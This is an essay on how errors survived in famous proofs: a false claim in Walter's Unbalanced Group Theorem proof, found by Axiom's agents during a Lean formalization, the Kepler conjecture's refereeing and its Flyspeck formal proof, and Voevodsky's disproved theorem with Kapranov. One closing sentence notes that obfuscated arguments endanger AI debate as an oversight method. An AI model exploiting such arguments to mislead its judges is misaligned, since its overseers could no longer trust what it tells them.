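While translating the literature, the agents found a false claim in a 1986 publication by John Walter. Walter was proving the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which deals with a difficulty in Brauer's method. The centralizer of an involution often contains a part of odd order that obscures the structure group theorists want to study. In *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, Cook (2026) writes O(G) for the largest normal subgroup of G with odd order and C_G(t) for the centralizer of t in G, and calls G unbalanced if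 O(C_G(t)) is not contained in O(G) for some involution t.

For example, let G be the alternating group on seven cards, which has 2,520 elements. It is simple and has even order, so O(G) contains only the identity. Let t be the element that swaps cards 1 and 2 and cards 3 and 4. G contains 105 elements of this form, all conjugate to each other, so the centralizer of t has 2,520 ÷ 105 = 24 elements.

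Two of those 24 move only cards 5, 6 and 7, cycling them in one direction or the other. With the identity, they form a normal subgroup of the centralizer, of order 3. Since 3 is the largest odd number that divides 24, this subgroup is O(C_G(t)). It does not lie inside O(G), so G is unbalanced. With six cards, the centralizer has 360 ÷ 45 = 8 elements, so its only subgroup of odd order is the identity, and the group is balanced.

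If every unbalanced group had to be treated as a new possibility, the classification would have been much harder. The theorem says that imbalance has only a few known causes. Gilman and Solomon (1979), in *Finite Groups with Small Unbalancing 2-Components*, stated it when it was still a conjecture and supplied one link in the proof. In an unbalanced group G, the troublesome odd part must act on a component of G, a subgroup that is essentially a simple group once one ignores its centre and any part of odd order. That simple group must be one of these:

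- a group of Lie type over a field of odd order;
- an alternating group on an odd number of objects;
- PSL₃(4), a group of 3 × 3 matrices over the field with four elements;
- the sporadic group found by Dieter Held.

The alternating group on seven cards is in the second family, as the theorem requires.

### The claim that failed

At one point Walter assumed that a particular family of groups was closed under an operation involving centralizers, meaning that the simple groups produced by applying the operation to members of the family were always in the family too. Even numbers, for example, are closed under addition but not under halving, because half of 6 is 3.

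The agents' counterexample starts from PSL₂(49), which is constructed like PSL₂(7) but with entries from the field of 49 elements. The integers modulo 7 form a smaller field inside this one. Raising each number to the seventh power leaves those seven unchanged and changes the other 42. Doing this twice raises each number to the 49th power, which returns it to its original value.

Applying this operation to all four entries of a matrix therefore gives a symmetry of PSL₂(49) that undoes itself when repeated, so it can serve as the involution t. The elements of PSL₂(49) that commute with t are the ones it leaves unchanged. They form a group of order 336, and the simple group inside it is PSL₂(7), of order 168.

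PSL₂(49) belongs to Walter's family but PSL₂(7) does not, so the claim of closure is false. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), PSL₂(7) is excluded because 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime that is one less than a power of 2. A reader who tried PSL₂(121) would not have found this problem, because the same operation leads to PSL₂(11) and 11 is not a Mersenne prime. Testing an example would expose the error only if the group's smaller field had one of the exceptional sizes.

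This is a short calculation for a group theorist. The step was small enough for a competent reader to judge, as checking in small steps requires. But it was also plausible, so a reader could accept it as a routine property of a well-known family without checking the exceptions.

### A new route to the same theorem

The counterexample disproved the claim but not the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Axiom could have repaired the proof with the argument from the second-generation series, but 虎嗅网 reports that this would have added many new prerequisites. The team instead consulted Lyons and Solomon, who had worked on the original classification. Another possible repair came from a theory Solomon had developed in 1976 about the largest components that occur in centralizers of involutions.

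The agents then proved a new result, "Preservation of simple tops". The top of a component is the simple group left after removing the centre and the odd part. Walter had needed to know that an operation on groups keeps its results in a fixed family. The new theorem instead concerns comparisons between certain subgroups, and shows that under the required conditions the relevant simple group carries over from one to the other. Together with existing results, this proved the Unbalanced Group Theorem in the form the classification uses. Axiom set out the argument in a 35-page paper.

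After the formalization was finished, Axiom's mathematicians noticed a shorter route through first-generation methods that does not need the new theorem, according to 机器之心. The older literature apparently already contained enough to avoid Walter's false claim, which makes the repair look less precarious in hindsight. On the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues fairly describe the problem as an issue in "a published argument" for the theorem.

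### The rest of the errata

Axiom counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that it had to resolve, and called the one in the Unbalanced Group Theorem the most substantial. Most of the other problems it found were typographical errors, errors in tables, or hypotheses that an author had forgotten to state.

A more serious error was in Aschbacher and Smith's volumes, which had closed the quasithin gap. One lemma states that two quantities are equal, but the agents found a counterexample in SL₂(5), the group of 2 × 2 matrices of determinant 1 with entries modulo 5. One of the quantities is 1 there, while the equation requires it to be 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality makes the lemma true, but a later part of the proof had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the cases that the corrected lemma no longer handled.

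When a false lemma is corrected, someone must also check every argument that cites it. In this repair the corrected lemma was weaker, so any of those arguments might have needed the false version. A proof assistant does this check automatically, because it rejects any argument that still relies on the equation. Readers of a printed proof have to trace the citations themselves, across two volumes in this case and hundreds of papers in others.

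The published totals count different things. 虎嗅网 mentions several hundred anomalies, of which 34 were major. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The project cites 715 papers and books, but 47 out of 715 is not a meaningful error rate, because the agents may not have translated every cited work in full. The errata are strong evidence that an important proof can still contain dozens of errors after decades of use by specialists, and that these errors can matter to somebody checking each inference even if the theorem is true.

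### An unwritten part and a published mistake

A reader could find the quasithin gap by going through the parts of the classification and asking where each proof had appeared, without having to detect a subtle mistake in group theory. Serre asked questions of this kind, and the specialists knew the answer, although some of them did not regard it as a serious objection. The same check would not have exposed Walter's error, because the Unbalanced Group Theorem had a published proof.

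The two failures also differ in how long they took to find and to repair. By Aschbacher's account, experts knew about the missing quasithin proof by the mid-1990s, and the delay after that was mostly due to the amount of mathematics still to do. Walter's false claim stood for four decades, but once the agents had a counterexample, they and their human colleagues found a way around the claim in less than a month.

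The forty years Walter's proof spent in print should not count as forty years of testing, either. Other mathematicians relied on the Unbalanced Group Theorem, but because the theorem is true, their results gave them no reason to recheck the proof. Using a theorem can reveal that it is false, if it leads to a contradiction or a counterexample, but is a poor way to discover that a true theorem has a bad proof.

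A formal proof makes both kinds of failure harder to overlook. Lean would have rejected Walter's closure claim in the general form he used, and it can list every axiom and unfinished placeholder on which a theorem depends. But it will not list an assumption as unproved if the assumption is written into the theorem itself. Gorenstein's 1983 announcement that the list of simple groups was complete was in effect a theorem of this kind, because it assumed that Mason had finished the quasithin case.

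## The Kepler conjecture: twelve referees who stopped short of certainty

The proof of the Kepler conjecture was complete when it reached a journal, unlike the proof of the classification, part of which was still unwritten when Gorenstein announced the result. In 1999 the *Annals of Mathematics* gave the Kepler proof to a panel of twelve referees. They worked for about four years and found no error in anything they tested, but would not certify the whole proof. Nobody has refuted it since. Mathematicians preparing a more detailed version found and repaired a gap in it, and a formal proof of the theorem followed in 2014.

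### The conjecture and why it is hard

The density of a packing is the share of a container that the balls fill, in the limit as the container grows. Johannes Kepler described the cannonball pyramid in 1611 as the tightest packing possible. Its density is π/√18, or about 0.74048.

The figure follows from the pyramid's pattern, which repeats in cubes with a ball centred at each corner and in the middle of each face. If the balls have radius 1, they touch along the diagonal of a face, so the diagonal is 4 and the edge of the cube is 2√2. The cube has volume 16√2. It contains an eighth of each of the eight corner balls and half of each of the six face balls, which makes four balls in all, with a total volume of 16π/3. Dividing the volume of the balls by the volume of the cube gives π/(3√2), which equals π/√18.

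Showing that no irregular arrangement does better is much harder. Jeffrey Lagarias, who edited the proof in book form as *The Kepler Conjecture* (Hales and Ferguson, 2011), explains that twelve balls can touch a central one so that it fills about 75.5 per cent of its Voronoi cell, the region of points closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre. A proof therefore can't work by showing that every ball fills at most 74.048 per cent of its own cell. The central ball's neighbours must fill less of theirs, so a proof needs a rule for sharing space among nearby balls. Lagarias estimates that such a rule involves about 40 balls, each with three coordinates, or some 120 variables in all.

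### Hsiang's claim

Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, announced a proof in 1990 that used averages of neighbouring Voronoi cells, and submitted it to the *Annals*. The reviewers found difficulties, and Hsiang sent the paper to the *International Journal of Mathematics* instead of resubmitting it. That journal received the paper in November 1992 and a revision the following March, and had published all 93 pages by the end of 1993.

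John Conway, Hales, Douglas Muder and Neil Sloane objected to the published proof, and in 1994 Hales set out the objections in detail, with explicit counterexamples. The critics rejected some of Hsiang's methods as well as particular claims, so correcting the claims would not have saved the proof. Hsiang published a reply and stood by the paper, but most mathematicians do not accept the proof. Hales was a competitor, which is a reason for some caution about his verdict, but anyone can check his counterexamples, and the *Annals* reviewers had already found problems in the proof.

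Hales recalls that the dispute made the subject "toxic" for a few years. It also gave the *Annals* good reason to be careful with the next claimed proof.

### How the 1998 proof works

Hales and Ferguson announced their proof in August 1998 and published it as six preprints. They began with the rule for dividing space among the balls, which combines Voronoi cells with tetrahedra whose corners are ball centres. The rule gives each ball a score that depends only on nearby balls. The conjecture follows if no arrangement of neighbours can score better than those in the densest known packings.

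The rule takes 49 pages to define. Hales and Ferguson accepted this length because they had designed the rule to split the score into parts that they could bound separately. However, it made the first step of the proof harder for readers. In *Dense sphere packings* (2015), a review of Hales's later book on the proof, Lagarias notes that it is difficult even to check that the rule divides space legitimately.

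Next, suppose that some arrangement does score better. The direction from the central ball to each nearby ball gives a point on a sphere, and joining points whose balls are close together gives a planar graph. Hales and Ferguson proved that the graph of any counterexample must be "tame", meaning that it satisfies a list of conditions. For example, no face can have more than eight sides. The "main estimate", a long estimate of the scores of different regions on the sphere, supplies the most important of the properties behind these conditions.

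A Java program then listed the tame graphs. It started with a polygon, repeatedly added faces, and abandoned any partial drawing that could no longer become tame. Wrongly abandoning a drawing could lose a counterexample, although keeping too many would only waste time. The resulting list, called the archive, had 5,128 graphs.

Each graph leaves open the exact positions of the balls, which have to satisfy complicated conditions on lengths, angles and volumes. Hales and Ferguson replaced these with looser, linear conditions, which computers handle well. If the looser conditions have no solution, the graph cannot come from a real packing. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the conditions x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Writing y for x², and keeping only the fact that y is at least 4, leaves the linear conditions x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4.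 These have no solution, since x + y would be at least 6, so the original conditions have none either. The proof needed about 100,000 calculations of this kind, called linear programs. This method cannot eliminate the graphs of the densest known packings, which Hales treated by a separate argument.

Finally, the proof relies throughout on about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, most of them about tetrahedra whose edge lengths lie within given limits. A computer cannot test every possible length, so the programs used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers. For example, suppose the claim is that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Over that range arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, which shows only that the difference is above 1 − 1.11 = −0.11. Cutting the range at 1.5 and repeating the calculation gives lower bounds of about 0.017 for the first half and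 0.39 for the second, which proves the claim. With six variables, one for each edge of a tetrahedron, the number of pieces grows quickly, and much of the programming went into keeping it down.

### Four years of refereeing

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, had invited the submission. The journal hosted a conference to start the review. Gábor Fejes Tóth, whose father László had proposed the general strategy for the proof in the 1950s, led the panel of referees. Much of the work took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest.

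The referees had about 250 pages of ordinary mathematics and more than three gigabytes of code and data. The text was a set of separate papers whose notation and definitions varied slightly. MacPherson asked for a more polished manuscript, but Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year on it.

The referees had to decide whether the programs did what the proof needed, and running them again would not have settled that. They reconstructed the reasoning behind the steps, studied the assumptions and logic behind the code, and ran consistency checks and some computer experiments, but they did not read all of the code. Hales's programs came to more than 50,000 lines in several languages, and Ferguson's to 137,000, much of it copied. Hales and colleagues later wrote that the referees gave only a "passing glance" to the Java program that listed the graphs. The programs for the inequalities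 would have been hard for even a patient reader to follow, because they change the processor's rounding rule in at least 400 places, and each change affects every calculation until the next one.

The *Guest Editors' Foreword* (Fejes Tóth and Lagarias, 2006) to the detailed proof gives the fullest statement of what the referees found. In a passage that Hales and colleagues quote, it explains that the many inequalities have little internal structure, which makes it hard for people to check every step reliably. When the referees checked specific assertions in detail, they found them "essentially correct in every case tested". They became strongly convinced that the approach was essentially correct and that it led to calculations of manageable size.

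Fejes Tóth reported to the journal that he was 99 per cent certain of the proof but that the panel could not certify it completely. MacPherson discussed the outcome at a 2004 Royal Society meeting, covered in *Welcome to the maths lab* (Rachel Thomas, 2004). He said the journal had hoped to build confidence in computer-assisted proofs by verifying this one from end to end, and "we failed". Wherever the referees looked, they had found things "just as Hales said", but the whole proof was too much for them to examine. Hales writes that they "became exhausted and quit".

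The *Annals* published an abridged version in 2005. *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the detailed proof in a special issue in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it.

The journal also changed its policy. It had been using teams of referees to check the computer parts of such proofs thoroughly. Under the new policy, referees still check the conventional mathematics, but they might not read the computer part line by line. They look instead at what the authors did to avoid or reduce errors. The editors compared this to the way journals treat experiments, and said they would welcome new proofs of the same theorems by other methods. Robert Connelly, a mathematician at Cornell, had suggested soon after the announcement that checking the proof might be more like replicating an experiment than reading line by line, according to American Scientist's *The Proof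 Is in the Packing*.

### What was wrong all the same

After the referees reported, Hales decided to have a computer check the proof. This required a much more explicit text, which he called the blueprint. Writing it exposed an incomplete argument in the main estimate.

The estimate is easiest to prove when every region on the sphere is a simple polygon, with one boundary that never touches itself. But a region might contain an island, such as three balls joined in a triangle and connected to nothing else. Hales slid the island rigidly around the central ball until it came close enough to another ball for a new edge to join them. Sliding leaves the relevant scores unchanged, and repeating this turns every region into a polygon.

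Balls cannot overlap, so their centres must stay at least 2 apart. Hales had not considered that a ball on the island might hit another beyond a nearby edge and block the slide before the new edge could form. The claim that one can always reduce to polygons was true, but its proof had a gap.

The repair takes up about thirteen pages of the revision that Hales and colleagues published in 2010. They prove that two such balls never touch by assuming that they do and deriving a contradiction for each possible number of edges passing between them. With three edges, for example, the angle between the two balls, measured around a suitable axis, would have to be less than 1.4 radians and also contain two separate angles of at least 0.7 radians each, which total at least 1.4.

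The revision also lists errata, most of which are misprints or unclear wording. The table shows the gap and some of the other corrections.

| Part of the proof | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction to polygons | Nobody had ruled out a blocked slide | Thirteen pages of new argument |
| Bound on each half of a four-sided cluster | It does not follow from the theorem cited for it | New cases and further computer calculations |
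| Estimate that combines two ways of dividing space | Nobody had shown that the two are compatible | A simpler division and a routine calculation |
| Conditions defining one type of tetrahedron | They leave some tetrahedra out | A broader condition |
| Statement of the main estimate | Later arguments apply it to smaller regions than it mentions | New wording, since the proof already covers them |
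| A numerical constant | 0.2274 in place of 0.02274 | The right decimal |

Formal verification supported the computer parts of the proof that it covered. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow proved that the original archive of graphs was complete, though only 2,771 of its graphs were needed; the rest were duplicates or not tame. Steven Obua then used formally checked linear programs to eliminate 2,565 of these. The other 206 needed additional constraints that he had not yet formalized.

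The formal work uncovered a bug in the Java program, in code that exploited symmetry to save time. The original calculation never ran the faulty code, so its list of graphs was correct, and even a careful check of that list would not have revealed the bug. But when Hales adapted the program for a draft of the new proof, the bug caused it to miss two graphs.

### Flyspeck

Hales announced the formal proof project in January 2003 and called it Flyspeck, a word built around the initials of "formal proof of Kepler". He admits he started it out of frustration, to bypass the referees. A large international team finished on 10 August 2014, and the official account, with 22 authors, appeared in 2017. Hales estimates that the project took 20 work-years and produced about half a million lines of proof scripts, several times as many as the Rocq proof of the odd-order theorem.

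The team formalized a different proof from the one the referees had read. As Hales filled in the details of the old text, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a simpler way of dividing space, and Hales rebuilt the argument around it. He kept the general plan, but the nonlinear inequalities were all new. The team also corrected hundreds of small errors. In their 2017 account, Hales and colleagues say they cannot claim to have verified the original proof or its code.

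The theorem in the proof assistant HOL Light is short enough for a reader to compare with the conjecture. It represents a packing by the set V of its centres, any two of which are at least 2 apart. For every packing V there must be a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

number of centres within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

Dividing by r³ turns the left side into the approximate density inside a sphere of radius r, and the right side into π/√18 + c/r. The term c/r allows for balls that cross the edge of the sphere, and it approaches zero as r grows.

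HOL Light checked the written mathematics, the linear programs and the nonlinear inequalities. The inequalities took by far the longest. The team split them into more than 23,000 pieces, and checking these took about 5,000 processor hours on a cloud service. A second run at Radboud University gave identical results. A modified version of HOL Light then combined the pieces, accepting a result from another session only if all the definitions behind it were exactly the same.

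Bauer and Nipkow had classified the tame graphs in another proof assistant, Isabelle. The team translated the statement of their result into HOL Light by hand, without its proof, and the HOL Light proof assumes it. Hales and colleagues considered this their greatest vulnerability to error, but noted that translating the statement is routine and that both systems read the list of graphs from the same file. People still had to confirm that the Isabelle and HOL Light parts fitted together, even though each had passed a mechanical check.

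In the retrospective, Hales still calls the hand translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison have since produced a second translation, partly by machine, but Hales writes that somebody still needs to compare the two.

Most of his other criticisms are about how the team built the proof. He thinks one should never try to verify code that was not written with verification in mind, and the team broke this rule with the program that generates planar graphs. Hales had to verify a HOL Light translation of an Isabelle translation of an ML translation of his old Java program, which stored the same information about each graph several times. Contributors also brought in three subtly different list libraries. And the team kept two versions of the mathematics, one for people and one for the computer, which took considerable effort to keep consistent.

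These criticisms give no reason to doubt the theorem. At least three groups have run all parts of the verification, including an anonymous referee of the 2017 paper. That referee's task was far more manageable than the 1999 panel's, because a computer could recheck the inferences. Mark Adams, who audited Flyspeck, still recommends assuming that the authors may have cheated, since someone under pressure to finish could exploit a flaw in the software.

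### What 99 per cent could mean

Fejes Tóth's figure cannot have come from the spot checks alone. Suppose a proof makes 10,000 separate claims, exactly one is false, and referees test 300 at random. They will miss the false one 97 per cent of the time. To have a 99 per cent chance of catching it, they would have to test 9,900. Spot checks that find no errors can show that false claims are rare, but they are weak evidence that there are none. In a proof that works by eliminating every possible counterexample, one wrong elimination can leave the theorem unproved.

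The referees had other grounds for confidence. They understood why the method should work. Hales and Ferguson had written separate programs for the inequalities and used each to look for bugs in the other. The method also left a great deal of freedom in choosing the inequalities, so a false one could probably have been replaced. And most mathematicians already believed the conjecture.

These are reasons to think that the theorem was true and that the method could prove it, but they are much weaker evidence that every step was right. If the 99 per cent referred to the theorem or the method, later work supports it, although one success cannot show whether 99 was a better figure than 90. If it meant that the text had no gaps or false steps, it was too high, at least for the version published in 2006. The foreword's phrase "essentially correct" suggests that the reviewers were referring to the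 theorem or the method.

The proof could have a gap even though every claim the referees tested held up. The reduction to polygons was true, and a referee who tried it on examples would have seen it work. But the text never mentioned a possible collision, so there was no assertion about it to test. Several other errors in the table are also hard to find by sampling claims, because they concern whether a result covers the way another part of the proof uses it. A spot check can find these errors only if the referee also goes back to the cited result and compares its conditions with the new use. The panel had 250 pages and several gigabytes to get through, so it could do that for only part of the proof.

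## Voevodsky's errors: a counterexample disbelieved for fifteen years

Hales took up proof assistants after the *Annals* referees gave up on checking his whole proof. Vladimir Voevodsky, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, started using them after he found a mistake in his own work that readers had missed for about seven years. In 2013 he had to accept a worse error, that the main theorem of a paper he had written with Mikhail Kapranov as a young man was false. Carlos Simpson had given a counterexample fifteen years earlier.

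Voevodsky told both stories in the slides for a 2014 talk, *Univalent Foundations*. The slides are the main source for what he and his readers believed at the time, though he was recalling events from as much as 25 years earlier.

### A lemma that could not be saved

Voevodsky won the Fields Medal in 2002 for his work on motivic cohomology and a related conjecture (Grayson 2018, *The mathematical work of Vladimir Voevodsky*). A cohomology theory describes features of a shape, such as its holes, by attaching groups to it. For shapes defined by polynomial equations, mathematicians had several such theories and hoped to construct a universal one.

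Spencer Bloch published an important paper on the subject in 1986, and Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of Lemma 1.1. The new proof, which replaced one paragraph with thirty pages, did not become public until 1993. Suslin, Eric Friedlander and Voevodsky avoided the lemma by relying on "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers", which Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93.

In this setting, a presheaf assigns a group to every smooth shape and a map between groups to every map between shapes. A presheaf with transfers does the same for certain many-valued maps, such as the one that sends each number to its two square roots. A presheaf is homotopy invariant if multiplying any shape by a line, which for example turns a line into a plane, leaves its group unchanged. Voevodsky's main theorem is that if a presheaf with transfers is homotopy invariant, then so is the cohomology computed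 from it. The theorem holds over any perfect field, such as the rational numbers or any finite field.

Much of the theory depends on this result. *Cohomology of presheaves with oriented weak transfers* (2014) describes one of the central constructions as critically dependent on it, and notes that Mark Walker extended much of Voevodsky's theory to a wider setting. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied Voevodsky's paper in seminars and used it in their research, and none of them noticed a mistake.

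In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the subject at the Institute. Pierre Deligne, one of the mathematicians who had first proposed motivic cohomology, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that he could not save the lemma as stated. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma, which was enough for all the applications. In the quasithin part of the classification, however, the corrected lemma no longer covered every case in which the proof used it.

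The corrected argument appeared in 2006, when Mazza, Voevodsky and Weibel published the lectures as a book, *Lecture Notes on Motivic Cohomology*. The main theorem of the old paper is Theorem 13.8 in the book, and its proof takes up the last four lectures, nearly thirty pages. Neither the preface nor the introduction mentions that the original proof had failed.

Checking in small steps worked here once somebody did it. Deligne had advantages that few referees have, since he was an expert on the subject and the author explained the argument in person over many weeks. Nobody knows whether earlier readers checked the lemma and missed the mistake or took the lemma on trust.

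### What Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed

Voevodsky met Kapranov in 1988 or 1989, and they began working on an idea of Alexander Grothendieck's. Voevodskii and Kapranov (1990) announced their result in a two-page note, *∞-Groupoids as a model for a homotopy category*, and a full article followed in 1991. Voevodsky dates the paper to 1989, but the journal received the note in January 1990.

Grothendieck wanted to describe spaces using algebra. A space has points, paths between points, deformations of one path into another, deformations of those deformations, and so on. An ∞-groupoid has the same layers: objects, arrows between objects, arrows between arrows, without end. Every arrow has an inverse, at least up to an arrow in the next layer. Grothendieck proposed that ∞-groupoids carry the same information as homotopy types. Two spaces have the same homotopy type if they can be deformed into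 each other.

The difficulty is that natural laws for combining paths do not hold exactly. Suppose every path must take one minute, so joining two paths means travelling each at double speed. Joining p to q, and then the result to r, gives p and q fifteen seconds each and r thirty. Joining q to r first gives p thirty seconds and q and r fifteen each. The two combined paths follow the same route with different timing, so they are not equal, although one can be deformed into the other.

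In a strict ∞-groupoid, laws like this one hold as exact equations. In a weak one, they hold only up to an arrow in the next layer, which must satisfy further laws. Strict ∞-groupoids are therefore much easier to work with, and Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that every homotopy type comes from one.

This was a reasonable hope, because if paths may take any length of time, joining them adds the times, and it no longer matters which pair one joins first. Simon Henry explains in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) that Kapranov and Voevodsky wanted to extend this trick to every dimension. They replaced a path's length with pasting diagrams, which are patterns of cells glued together along their edges. If the theorem had been true, there would have been little reason to study weak ∞-groupoids.

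### The sphere that does not fit

In his October 1998 preprint, *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, Simpson shows that no strict ∞-groupoid can represent an ordinary sphere, the surface of a ball.

Imagine stretching a square rubber sheet over the sphere so that the whole edge of the sheet sits at one point. Such a sheet is an arrow in the second layer, from the path that stays at that point to itself. Two sheets a and b can go side by side, written a | b, or one above the other, written a / b. Let e be the sheet that lies entirely at the point. In a strict ∞-groupoid, adding e changes nothing, and four sheets in a two-by-two block give the same result whether one joins the rows first or the columns first. It follows that

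a / b = (a | e) / (e | b) = (a / e) | (e / b) = a | b

a / b = (e | a) / (b | e) = (e / b) | (a / e) = b | a

So a | b and b | a are exactly equal. Mathematicians call this the Eckmann–Hilton argument.

In an actual space, a | b and b | a are usually different, but the first can be deformed into the second by sliding a and b around each other, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Taking one route there and the other back carries a in a full circle around b. If both sheets wrap once around the sphere, no deformation can undo that full turn. A strict ∞-groupoid cannot represent the turn, because in it a | b and b | a are equal and both ways of passing do nothing.

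Simpson made this precise using homotopy groups, which record the ways of wrapping spheres of each dimension around a space. He showed that if a strict 3-groupoid, which has only the first few layers, had the right homotopy groups for the sphere, its three-dimensional part would split off from the rest. The sphere's third cohomology group would then be nonzero. That group is zero, so no such 3-groupoid exists.

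Others had already found that strict groupoids were too limited, but their results did not rule out Kapranov and Voevodsky's claim. Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins had required every arrow to have an exact inverse. Kapranov and Voevodsky required inverses only up to a higher arrow, and pointed out that the older result therefore did not apply. Clemens Berger's later result allowed these weaker inverses, but it concerned the standard method of turning a groupoid into a space, and Kapranov and Voevodsky had invented another. Simpson's argument covers any method that preserves homotopy groups, which theirs was supposed to do.

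### Why nothing was settled

Simpson concluded that if Propositions 2.7 and 3.5 of the 1991 article are true, then its Corollary 3.8 is false. He could not say where the proof went wrong, whereas critics of the claimed proof of the abc conjecture later did so for that proof. He suspected that the problem lay with identity elements, such as the sheet e, and wrote that the article was unclear about them. Joachim Kock, in *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, reports Simpson as concluding that one paper or the other must contain an error.

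Kapranov and Voevodsky had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky does not say what the objection was. It may have been the one from Brown and Higgins, which Kapranov and Voevodsky had answered correctly in print. If so, their good answer to a weaker objection may have made them too confident about a stronger one.

Voevodsky was sure until the autumn of 2013 that he and Kapranov were right. He later called the situation "outrageous" and gave two reasons for it: Simpson had not found a mistake in their proof, so it was unclear whether he or they had made one, and by 1998 Voevodsky and Kapranov both had strong reputations. Other researchers doubted the theorem enough to stop using it, but nobody came forward to challenge the two of them.

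Specialists were quicker to accept the counterexample. In *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012), Dimitri Ara treats Simpson's result as proved. Even without knowing where the mistake was, there were good reasons to side with Simpson: his central calculation was short and written out in full, it agreed with what Brown, Higgins and Berger had found, and the article it contradicted left out many details. But not everyone knew about the counterexample. An undated page about *Homotopy type theory*, on a website for mathematics institutes, credits Kapranov and Voevodsky with proving Grothendieck's conjecture.

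### Voevodsky's diagnosis and his response

Voevodsky wrote that the story of the bad lemma "got me scared", and he did not think it was an accident. He thought mathematicians hardly ever check an argument in detail if it is technical, comes from an author they trust, and looks like arguments they know to be correct. Each of these is a sensible reason for a busy reader to move on. The resemblance may be the most dangerous, since a reader who recognises a familiar pattern can easily overlook the one place where the new argument differs.

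Not all of his own examples fit this explanation. Bloch's argument was technical too, yet Suslin, who was working on the same subject, found the mistake soon after publication. His example of Mark Spivakovsky's proof of a famous conjecture about singularities fits better, because mathematicians believed the proof for several years before anyone found an error.

Around the time he found the bad lemma, Voevodsky was working on what he called 2-theories, in which the "formulas" are three-dimensional diagrams. Writing the proofs out rigorously would have taken enormous effort and produced a text that was very hard to read. He wondered who would make sure he had not forgotten something, when mistakes in much simpler arguments took years to find. He estimated that a mathematician's work is 5 per cent creative insight and 95 per cent self-verification, according to an Institute for Advanced Study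 announcement of one of his talks.

He decided that the only real long-term solution was to have computers check mathematical reasoning, but when he looked for a practical proof assistant around 2000, he could not find one. Hales and Simpson were among the few mathematicians he credits with persisting in this field. The error about ∞-groupoids cannot have led him to this decision, because he still believed the theorem at the time.

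Voevodsky's answer was univalent foundations, a proposed replacement for set theory as the basis of mathematics. Set theory builds every object out of sets, so even ½ and 0.5 can have different encodings, as Quanta Magazine's *Will Computers Redefine the Roots of Math?* explains. Univalent foundations start from types, which Rocq and several other proof assistants already used, and treat each type as a homotopy type, whose elements are like points in a space. A proof that two elements are equal is like a path between them. A new rule, the univalence axiom, lets mathematicians treat equivalent types as equal, so what they prove about one also holds for the other. Voevodsky first presented these ideas publicly in 2009, and in 2012–13 he organised a year of research on them at the Institute with Steve Awodey and Thierry Coquand. By 2014 he was doing his own mathematics with a proof assistant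 and no longer worried all the time about mistakes.

Voevodsky believed that the older foundations had been the main obstacle to checking proofs by computer. Later projects that didn't use univalent foundations suggest he overestimated this obstacle. Hales's team finished Flyspeck in HOL Light a few months after Voevodsky's talk, and Axiom has since translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean.

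### Finding the false sentence

When Voevodsky accepted that the theorem was false, no one had published an explanation of where the proof failed. Henry wrote in 2017 that this remained unclear, but he suspected the proof of Lemma 3.4, where Kapranov and Voevodsky seemed to assume that gluing two permitted pasting diagrams together always gives a permitted one. The article does not allow these diagrams to contain loops, but gluing can create a loop. In *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018), Henry described the main problem as underestimating how complicated pasting diagrams can be.

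Voevodsky died in September 2017. Almost three years later, *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (Hadzihasanovic, 2020) identified the crucial mistake. It was in the original paper's proof of Lemma 3.4, as some contributors to the forum MathOverflow had suspected, in a sentence that begins "Therefore there exists a sequence of 'elementary' transformations".

In the sentence, Kapranov and Voevodsky say that if two pasting diagrams represent the same arrow in a strict ∞-groupoid, one can always turn the first into the second by simple moves, such as regrouping cells or adding and removing cells that do nothing. Hadzihasanovic's counterexample uses the two ways of sliding sheets around each other on the sphere. In a strict ∞-groupoid, both count as doing nothing, so their diagrams represent the same arrow. But a series of simple moves from one diagram to the other would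 undo the full turn, which is impossible.

Following the counterexample far enough through the proof also exposed the false step. In principle anyone could have tried this in 1998, testing each claim on the sphere until one failed, but it was very hard to do. Kock had spent several years on a related problem and had tried hard to understand the article's ideas. In an online discussion, *Homotopy hypothesis* (2020), he said that he never got deep enough into the proof to see what went wrong.

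The word "therefore" makes the sentence look like a single step, but the claim covers diagrams of every dimension, and the authors did not say how to find the moves. A strict referee could have asked for a proof without knowing that the claim was false. But a sparsely written article contains many such sentences, most of them true, and a referee who demanded a proof of each would be asking for a much longer paper.

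From 1998 to 2020, mathematicians had a convincing reason to reject the theorem but had not agreed on which step of the proof was false. A judge who rejects an argument only after seeing the faulty step would have kept accepting this one. Obfuscated arguments pose the same danger for AI debate.

Finding the faulty step was still useful because it showed how much of the article could be saved. The first half of the proof connects spaces to an intermediate kind of object, and the second half connects those objects to strict ∞-groupoids. Simpson's counterexample could not show whether one half was wrong or both. Hadzihasanovic found the fatal mistake in the second half and proved a version of the first using a better class of diagrams.

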